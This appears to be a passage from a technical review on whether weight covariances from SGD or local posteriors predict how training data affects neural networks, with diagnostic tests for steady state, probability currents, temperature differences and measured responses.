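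In Pythia-14M, the influence of opening and closing brackets on each other changed sign early in training. The influence between induction tokens grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In another language model, giving induction patterns more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier. Such timing isn't possible with fixed data weights, and Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data during training instead.

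### When influence functions emerge from training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence as a change in the whole distribution of trained models and call their approach distributional data attribution. One can measure this change as a shift in the mean or as a distance between distributions. Kreer and colleagues describe their method as the mean-shift version, with a Gibbs posterior in place of the distribution that training produces.

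Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that the classical influence function emerges from training itself, even if the loss is not convex. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a small reweighting through every step of a run. Take gradient descent on the total loss, and let $\delta_k$ be the derivative of the network's weights after $k$ steps with respect to the importance of example $i$. Differentiating the update rule gives

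$$\delta_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,\delta_k-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(w_k),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian at that step. The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps, and the second adds the new push from example $i$. If the run settles at a minimum with an invertible Hessian $H$, and the learning rate is small enough, the earlier effects die away and $\delta_k$ converges to $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. Its dot product with the gradient of the query loss is the classical influence function.

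In this simple case, the result requires the run to settle at a minimum, stay there long enough that its earlier history no longer affects it, and end at the same minimum after the small reweighting. It does not require a posterior, a temperature or detailed balance. If different runs settle at different minima, each has its own influence function, so the influence at one checkpoint is only one sample from a distribution. Predicting the mean shift would require averaging over many checkpoints.

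Most runs stop before they have settled in every direction. If the curvature is $h$ and the gradient of example $i$ is $g$, then after $k$ steps at the minimum

$$\delta_k=-\frac{g}{h}\Big[1-(1-\eta h)^k\Big].$$

In a flat direction this is $-\eta kg$. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$, the influence formula gives $-g/(h+\gamma)$, which also equals $-\eta kg$ in a flat direction if $\gamma=1/(\eta k)$. The two agree in steep directions too, where both are close to $-g/h$. A penalty therefore has roughly the same effect as limiting how long the network trains.

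For training on the average loss, the penalty divided by $n\beta$ replaces $\gamma$. This ratio was 10 in the small transformer that Baker and colleagues studied and 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which correspond to 100 and 20 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. In this approximation, the covariances describe a brief period of further training from the checkpoint, not a complete run.

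### Which response matters?

Some researchers consider the posterior response worth measuring even if training responds differently. Wang and Murfet start from structural Bayesianism, Murfet and Troiani's hypothesis that the local posterior encodes a network's internal structure. A circuit limits which weights can change together without raising the loss, so how weights and losses vary around a checkpoint should carry information about the circuit. *Patterning in Practice* gives a similar reason for using averages over the posterior instead of the loss at a single point.

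On this view, the local posterior describes the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. Two optimisers that reached exactly the same weights would give the same susceptibilities for the same data and sampler settings. Retraining is not always a suitable test of a claim about one network, because a new run may form a different number of induction heads or put them in different places, so the new network may have no head that corresponds to the one under study. Switching off the original head would be a better test of what it does.

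The opposing view is that only the training response supports claims about how data affect a trained network. Claims that certain texts gave a model an ability, or that removing them would eliminate a bias, are about what would have happened in a different training run. The posterior response instead concerns a distribution whose temperature and penalty the researcher chose. Changing only the penalty can reverse the sign of an influence, as in the earlier two-weight example, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which sign describes training. Kreer and colleagues similarly call retraining experiments the gold standard for data attribution, because the purpose of attribution is to guide changes to the data.

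Defenders of the posterior can answer that the temperature and penalty set the level of detail, and that training on an orange may help a model with lemons at one level and hurt at another. This reasonably defends a claim about structure if the claim states the settings, but a developer cannot use it to decide whether to remove the oranges.

Researchers who use covariances to choose data largely accept this. Wang and Murfet retrained their networks to test whether the new data worked, and *Patterning in Practice* says that whether retraining produces a less biased model is "the claim to be tested". *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* identifies the link between Bayesian learning and the nonequilibrium dynamics of SGD as the main theoretical gap in its approach.

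## How can a breakdown be detected?

Retraining can reveal that a covariance was misleading, but it takes a lot of compute, and a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. Other tests can check most of the assumptions separately with less compute. Ordered from least to most compute, the tests check for a steady state, an accurate sampler, probability currents, and temperature differences between directions, and the last measures the response itself.

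The tests for currents and temperatures apply to the process that produces the fluctuations. This process is SGD if the covariances are computed from the weights visited during training, or the SGLD chain if they come from a separate sampler.

### Has training settled?

Whether training has settled can be tested with quantities logged during one run at a constant learning rate, such as the losses on some fixed examples and the weights' positions along a few fixed directions. If it has settled, the means and variances in an early window match those in a late one to within their standard errors. The standard errors must allow for the correlation between successive steps. In the two-weight model, a weight with curvature 0.1 takes 100 steps to relax at a learning rate of 0.1, so 10,000 steps determine its mean only as precisely as 50 independent values would.

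Comparing waiting times, as in the experiments on ageing networks, can detect changes that the loss does not show. In a steady state, the curve of squared displacement against elapsed time is the same at every age and levels off at twice the variance. Having the same curve at every age is not enough to establish a steady state, because a weight that diffuses freely along a flat direction also moves equally far at every age, but its curve never levels off.

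Yaida's relations, which balance the inward pull of the gradient against the spreading caused by the steps, provide another check. Yaida averages each side over the second half of the run so far, to discard early training. In a steady state the mean gradient is zero, so measuring the weights from any fixed point $c$ doesn't change the average of $w\cdot\nabla L$. If the average does change, it differs by $c\cdot\langle\nabla L\rangle$, and the weights are still drifting along $c$.

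A small mismatch may instead come from shuffling the data once per epoch, because successive minibatches are then not independent, as Itin points out.

If the test fails, the covariances of the slow quantities depend on when the recording started and how long it lasted. A passing result applies only to motions on timescales shorter than the recording, and does not show that the run would visit other minima if it continued.

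### Does the sampler reach its posterior?

The definition of the local posterior does not include the step size, batch size or chain length, so an estimate from SGLD should not depend on them. Changing only the batch size isolates the heating caused by minibatch noise. Running a longer chain tests whether the flat directions had time to relax.

Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps lets the chain explore equally far with smaller errors. Because both sampling errors are roughly proportional to the step size, doubling the estimate from the smaller step and subtracting the estimate from the larger one removes most of the error. For example, if at the larger step the minibatch noise has a tenth of the variance of the injected noise and the step size times the stiffness is 0.4, the chain's variance is 22% too large. At half the step size it is 11% too large, and the extrapolated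 value is only 1% too small.

Estimates can agree with each other and still share an error, for example if the posterior has two regions and every chain stays in the same one. Testing on a model with a known posterior can expose some of these errors. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a quadratic penalty has an exactly Gaussian posterior, so there is a formula for the covariance of any two losses. Deep linear networks resemble real networks more closely, but their known quantity is a learning coefficient, not a covariance.

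The static identity also allows a check on the real network. One gives a training example slightly more weight, runs a second chain with the same random numbers, and compares the shift in the average with the covariance from the original chain. For the posterior, the two are equal, so if the change in weight is small enough, any mismatch comes from sampling. For a quadratic loss, a force moves the mean of a settled chain by the correct amount whatever the noise, but the covariance contains the full sampling error. In the example with the larger step, the covariance would be 1.22 times the measured shift.

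If these tests fail, better sampling is needed. Even if they pass, the posterior may still be a poor choice. One can examine this by varying the temperature and the penalty.

### Correlations forwards and backwards in time

In equilibrium, the correlation between $x$ now and $y$ later equals the correlation between $y$ now and $x$ later:

$$\langle y(t+\tau)\,x(t)\rangle=\langle x(t+\tau)\,y(t)\rangle .$$

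At equilibrium, the correlation between one quantity now and a second quantity later equals the correlation between the second now and the first later. This symmetry holds for any two quantities that, unlike velocities, keep their sign when time runs backwards. *Thermodynamic Bound on the Asymmetry of Cross-Correlations* (Ohga, Ito and Kolchinsky, 2023) describes a violation as a widely used sign of a nonequilibrium steady state. For SGD, the test needs no extra training if the weights were logged often enough.

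Take the two-weight model with correlated noise, where the curvatures are 1 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the noise correlation is one half. Each minibatch disturbs both weights. The steep weight soon returns, while the flat one stays displaced for longer, so the steep weight now is a better guide to the flat weight later than the other way round. With time measured in steps times the learning rate, the difference is

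$$\langle w_2(t+\tau)w_1(t)\rangle-\langle w_1(t+\tau)w_2(t)\rangle=\Sigma_{12}\,\big(e^{-0.1\tau}-e^{-\tau}\big).$$

Divided by the two standard deviations, it peaks at 0.20, at a lag of about 26 steps.

For Gaussian fluctuations, the standard error of the difference at that lag is roughly $3.55/\sqrt n$ after $n$ steps, so the asymmetry reaches three standard errors after about 2,800 steps, or 28 relaxation times of the flatter weight. An asymmetry a tenth as large would need 280,000 steps. The original asymmetry would also need that many if both curvatures were 100 times smaller.

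These figures assume that the experimenter knows which pair of weights to examine. With 100 directions there are 4,950 pairs, and about 13 of them would exceed three standard errors by chance even without any current. The experimenter can avoid these false alarms by using one part of the run to choose a pair and the rest to test it.

Ohga and colleagues also define a normalised asymmetry from the behaviour at short lags:

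$$\chi=\lim_{\tau\to0}\frac{\langle y(t+\tau)x(t)\rangle-\langle x(t+\tau)y(t)\rangle}{2\sqrt{\Delta_x\,\Delta_y}},$$

where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the amounts by which each variable's correlation with itself has fallen at lag $\tau$. In the two-weight model its size is the noise correlation times $(h_1-h_2)/(h_1+h_2)$, or 0.41, whatever the learning rate and batch size. For systems that jump between a finite number of states, Ohga and colleagues prove that $|\chi|$ is at most $F/2\pi$, where $F$ is the entropy produced by going once round the most strongly driven cycle. In such a system, a value of 0.41 would imply a cycle that produces at least 2.6 units of entropy.

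If training has settled, a clear asymmetry shows that detailed balance fails, but the covariances may still predict static responses correctly. They do so exactly for the Langevin sampler with an added circulation, even though its peak asymmetry is 0.45, more than twice that of SGD with correlated noise.

### Loops and entropy production

A current also appears as a loop when one plots two variables against each other. *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems* (Battle, Broedersz and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to detect such loops in living systems without disturbing them. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* describes the procedure, which is to divide the plane into boxes and count how often the system crosses each boundary in each direction. The net number of crossings, divided by the length of the recording, estimates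 the current.

Battle and colleagues applied the method to primary cilia, hair-like sensors on kidney cells. They found that the cilia's angle and curvature circulated, although the cilia seemed to move at random. The review also gives a simulated example of two beads connected by springs, with one bead's surroundings five times as hot as the other's. The counts show a circulating flow, even though the beads' paths look like equilibrium motion.

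Any finite recording gives some nonzero net counts, even in equilibrium. For error bars, the review recommends resampling groups of consecutive transitions, because successive transitions are correlated. It also warns that any filtering must treat both directions of time alike. For example, replacing only one of two weights with an average of its recent values would delay it relative to the other and could create a false current.

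*Active membrane deformations of a minimal synthetic cell* summarises circulation with a single number, the net flow along a closed contour divided by the total size of the current there. This number is zero without circulation and reaches 1 or $-1$ if all the flow runs along the contour in one direction. The swept area that Adhikari and colleagues measured for SGD is easier to compute for many pairs of weights because it needs no boxes.

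Entropy production is harder to measure. It is defined by how often whole paths occur relative to their reversals, and even a long run rarely repeats them often enough to estimate those frequencies. The Harada–Sasa equality avoids counting paths, but it requires measuring the response of every variable.

With the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, a single current is enough to set a lower limit on entropy production. According to the review, the entropy produced during a recording is at least twice the square of the ratio of the current's mean to its standard deviation. The system must therefore produce at least 18 units of entropy before the mean current is three standard errors from zero. The two-weight model with correlated noise produces about 0.25 units per unit of training time (ten steps), so detecting a current this clearly would take at least about 700 steps, whichever loop is measured.

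Itin proposes a measure that avoids choosing a loop. For successive weights $w$ and $w'$ with Hessians $H(w)$ and $H(w')$, it is

$$A=(w'-w)^\top\big[H(w')-H(w)\big](w'-w).$$

Exchanging $w$ and $w'$ reverses the sign of $A$, so the mean of $A$ is zero if every step is as likely as its reverse. The ratio $2\langle A\rangle^2/\langle A^2\rangle$, where angle brackets denote means, is a lower bound on how distinguishable the forward and reversed steps are. Itin found a time asymmetry in convolutional image classifiers this way. However, $A$ is always zero for a quadratic loss, so this test would miss the current in the two-weight model. The mean of $A$ can also be nonzero because training is still drifting.

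### What a few variables can hide

Recording only some of a system's variables can hide a current. *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information* (Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues, 2022) studies two coupled variables driven by noise at different temperatures. The average path from one point to another differs from the average path back, which reveals the current. But a recording of only one variable looks exactly the same forwards and backwards in time, even though that variable violates the equilibrium fluctuation-response relation.

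In a linear system with Gaussian noise, a recording of any single linear combination of the variables is statistically reversible. SGD near a quadratic minimum is approximately such a system. A longer recording therefore does not help detect a breakdown, but a perturbation experiment can. Ohga and colleagues suggest pairing a single recorded variable with its own square, but this cannot work here because both come from the same reversible recording.

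Unobserved variables can also hide a breakdown of detailed balance in systems that jump between states. *Quantifying Broken Detailed Balance in Transcription* (2024) analyses a gene that switches between two states and produces RNA molecules. The full system has a current, but the number of molecules on its own satisfies detailed balance.

In general, partial data give only a lower limit on entropy production, as *Tightest bound on hidden entropy production from partially observed dynamics* (2021) shows for the irreversibility of an observed path. The limit can be far too low to be useful. Lucente and colleagues cite an analysis of when cows stand and lie down, which gave a lower limit of only $2.4\times10^{-21}$ calories an hour on the energy cows use to decide which to do.

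The choice of directions matters in a network with a million weights, because two random combinations of the weights add together many loops, some clockwise and some anticlockwise, which may largely cancel. The most promising pairs of directions have different curvatures and strongly correlated gradient noise, because a current near a minimum requires both.

### Comparing temperatures between directions

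When the noise is proportional to the curvature, it causes an error that no test for currents can detect. The correlation matrix of the weights at lag $\tau$ is then a constant times $e^{-H\tau}$, which is symmetric in any coordinates, so the forward and backward correlations agree for every pair of weights at every lag. Yet with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the estimated responses can be wrong by a factor of 100.

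One can detect a breakdown by multiplying the variance of the weights in each direction by the curvature in that direction. A single temperature would make these products equal, but with a learning rate of 0.1 and noise variances of 1 and 0.01, they are 0.05 and 0.0005. In a large network, one can find the directions of highest curvature using Hessian-vector products, without storing the whole Hessian, and then record the weights along them.

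Finite steps inflate the product, but for plain SGD multiplying it by $1-\eta h/2$ removes this effect.

A variance measured over $n$ steps has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(\eta hn)}$. Recording for ten relaxation times gives an error of 45%, which is small enough to detect a 100-fold difference, but this already takes 10,000 steps for a curvature of 0.01. A shorter recording misses part of the variance and makes the apparent temperature of a flat direction too low. If the apparent temperature rises when the recording is twice as long, the direction has not settled.

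The covariances between directions also need checking, because correlated noise produces a false cross-response even when the products of variance and stiffness agree. For an SGLD chain, the variance times the total stiffness, $n\beta h+\gamma$, should equal 1 in every direction, so the required value is known in advance.

The table shows the results of these tests for four versions of the two-weight model. The curvatures are 1 and 0.01 when the noise is proportional to the curvature, and 1 and 0.1 otherwise.

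| Noise | Peak time asymmetry | Variance times curvature | Correlation between weights | Error in predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | None |
| Proportional to curvature | 0 | 0.05 and 0.0005 | 0 | Factor of 100 |
| Correlated | 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.91 where the true value is 0 |
| Isotropic, with added circulation | 0.45 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | None |

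The prediction can be wrong even when there is a common temperature, because a change in the data may alter the noise as well as the loss. Measurements of the unperturbed weights cannot show how much the noise would change.

### Measuring the response

The most direct test changes the data slightly and continues training. Starting from one checkpoint, one branch multiplies the loss on a chosen group of examples by $1+\delta$ and another multiplies it by $1-\delta$. If $\varphi_+$ and $\varphi_-$ are the resulting values of the observable, then

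$$\text{measured slope}=\frac{\varphi_+-\varphi_-}{2\delta}.$$

Repeating the experiment with half the value of $\delta$ shows whether the response is linear. If the intended change involves drawing some examples more often, the test should also draw them more often rather than multiply their losses, because the two methods affect the gradient noise differently.

Both branches should use the same minibatches and other random numbers. In the two-weight model, both branches then receive identical noise, which cancels when they are compared. Suppose a force of 0.01 acts on a weight with curvature 0.1 and variance 0.5. The force shifts the mean by 0.1, while the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 1. If only the final weights are compared, measuring the shift to three standard errors would take 900 pairs of independent runs, but only one pair with shared random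 numbers.

In a real network the kicks depend on the weights, so as the branches' weights diverge, their kicks do too, and the advantage gradually fades. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) appears to be the largest study so far to use this design. Truong trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, selected 114 checkpoints from 20 fresh runs, and continued each checkpoint in three pairs of branches. The two branches of a pair started with the same weights and optimiser state and were trained on the same minibatches, but one had three times the normal weight decay for the first 200 steps. The response was the difference between the logarithms of their test losses.

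Truong defined reproducibility as the variance between checkpoints divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated continuations. It was 0.934 at 500 steps, 0.594 at 1,000 and 0.531 at 2,000. The variance between checkpoints grew, but the variance between continuations grew much faster. Averaging eight pairs per checkpoint would bring the reproducibility at 2,000 steps back to about 0.90.

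Small numerical differences would distort the measured response, so Truong ran some control branches twice and required the weights, optimiser states and outputs to match bit for bit. The code also checked that no branch shared memory with its checkpoint, because with shared memory, training one branch could change the starting point of the other.

The copy must include the optimiser state, which can carry the effects of earlier steps. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) proposes a test for such memory. The test applies two interventions in succession and measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on the first. It then repeats the experiment, resetting the optimiser between the two interventions. If the dependence disappears, momentum or similar stored quantities were responsible.

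Truong's experiment shows that a short-term training response can be reproducible enough to compare with a prediction, at least in a small network. However, it did not test a covariance prediction. It changed the weight decay, not the data, and used only one perturbation strength, so it could not show whether the response was linear.

Another of Truong's results is a reason not to calibrate the comparison on a single run. Fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, representations and gradients helped predict how its response differed from the run's average. They seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints from different runs by 16%, but 30% of the control analyses with scrambled measurements did at least as well. A temperature fitted to one run might also fail on another.

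Predictions from covariances can be tested by plotting measured slopes against predicted ones for many groups of examples. If the covariances come from SGD, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin, whose slope determines the temperature. If they come from a posterior, the posterior's definition fixes the line in advance. If the points lie on a different straight line, the covariances are wrong by a common factor. If the points scatter widely, beyond the measurement error, no single factor can correct the covariances.

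*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a retraining experiment that, like the others, tested only the direction of the response. The experiment used a 15-million-parameter transformer that generates grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The covariances suggested that sparser grids would make this connectivity easier to learn. When retrained, the network learned faster on data weighted towards sparse grids than on data weighted towards dense ones.

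A short continuation of training can also test the size of the response, using the dynamic relation. For a constant force, the predicted response after a time $t$ is the drop in the correlation function over that time, divided by the temperature. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, a unit force moves the steep weight by 1 in 100 steps and the flat weight by 9.5, out of a final shift of 100. At the steep weight's temperature, the dynamic relation predicts 1 and 0.095. The 100-fold error for the flat weight is therefore visible after 100 steps, although that weight needs 1,000 steps to relax.

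One should compare response and correlation separately for each direction in weight space or each group of examples, because averages over all weights, like those of Mignacco and Urbani, can hide a breakdown in individual directions or groups. If the relation holds in these tests, that result would apply only to the perturbations and training times tested, not to a full retraining.

### From test results to remedies

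The remedy depends on which test fails, because more sampling cannot correct a badly chosen posterior, and changing the posterior cannot fix a chain that has not settled.

| Test outcome | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late windows differ, or displacement keeps growing | Training has not reached a steady state | Train longer at a constant learning rate, or measure the response |
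| SGLD estimates change with step size, batch size or chain length | The chain does not sample the local posterior accurately | Better sampling: smaller or adaptive steps, larger batches, longer chains |
| SGLD estimates are stable, but conclusions change with the temperature or penalty | The answer depends on the choice of posterior | A different posterior, with a penalty matched to the length of training of interest, checked against measured responses |
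| Correlations differ forwards and backwards in a settled run | A current flows, and for plain SGD near a minimum some covariances mispredict responses | A generalised relation that replaces the temperature with the matrix $H\Sigma$, or covariances from a separate sampler |
| No asymmetry, but variance times curvature differs between directions | Each direction has its own temperature | A separate temperature for each direction, or covariances from a separate sampler |
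| Variance times curvature is uniform and the weights are uncorrelated, but measured slopes disagree with the covariances | The change in the data alters the noise, or the push is too large | Try a smaller push; if the mismatch remains, use the measured response |
| Short continuations agree with the covariances, but full retraining does not | New runs reach different solutions | Measure the response over several full training runs |
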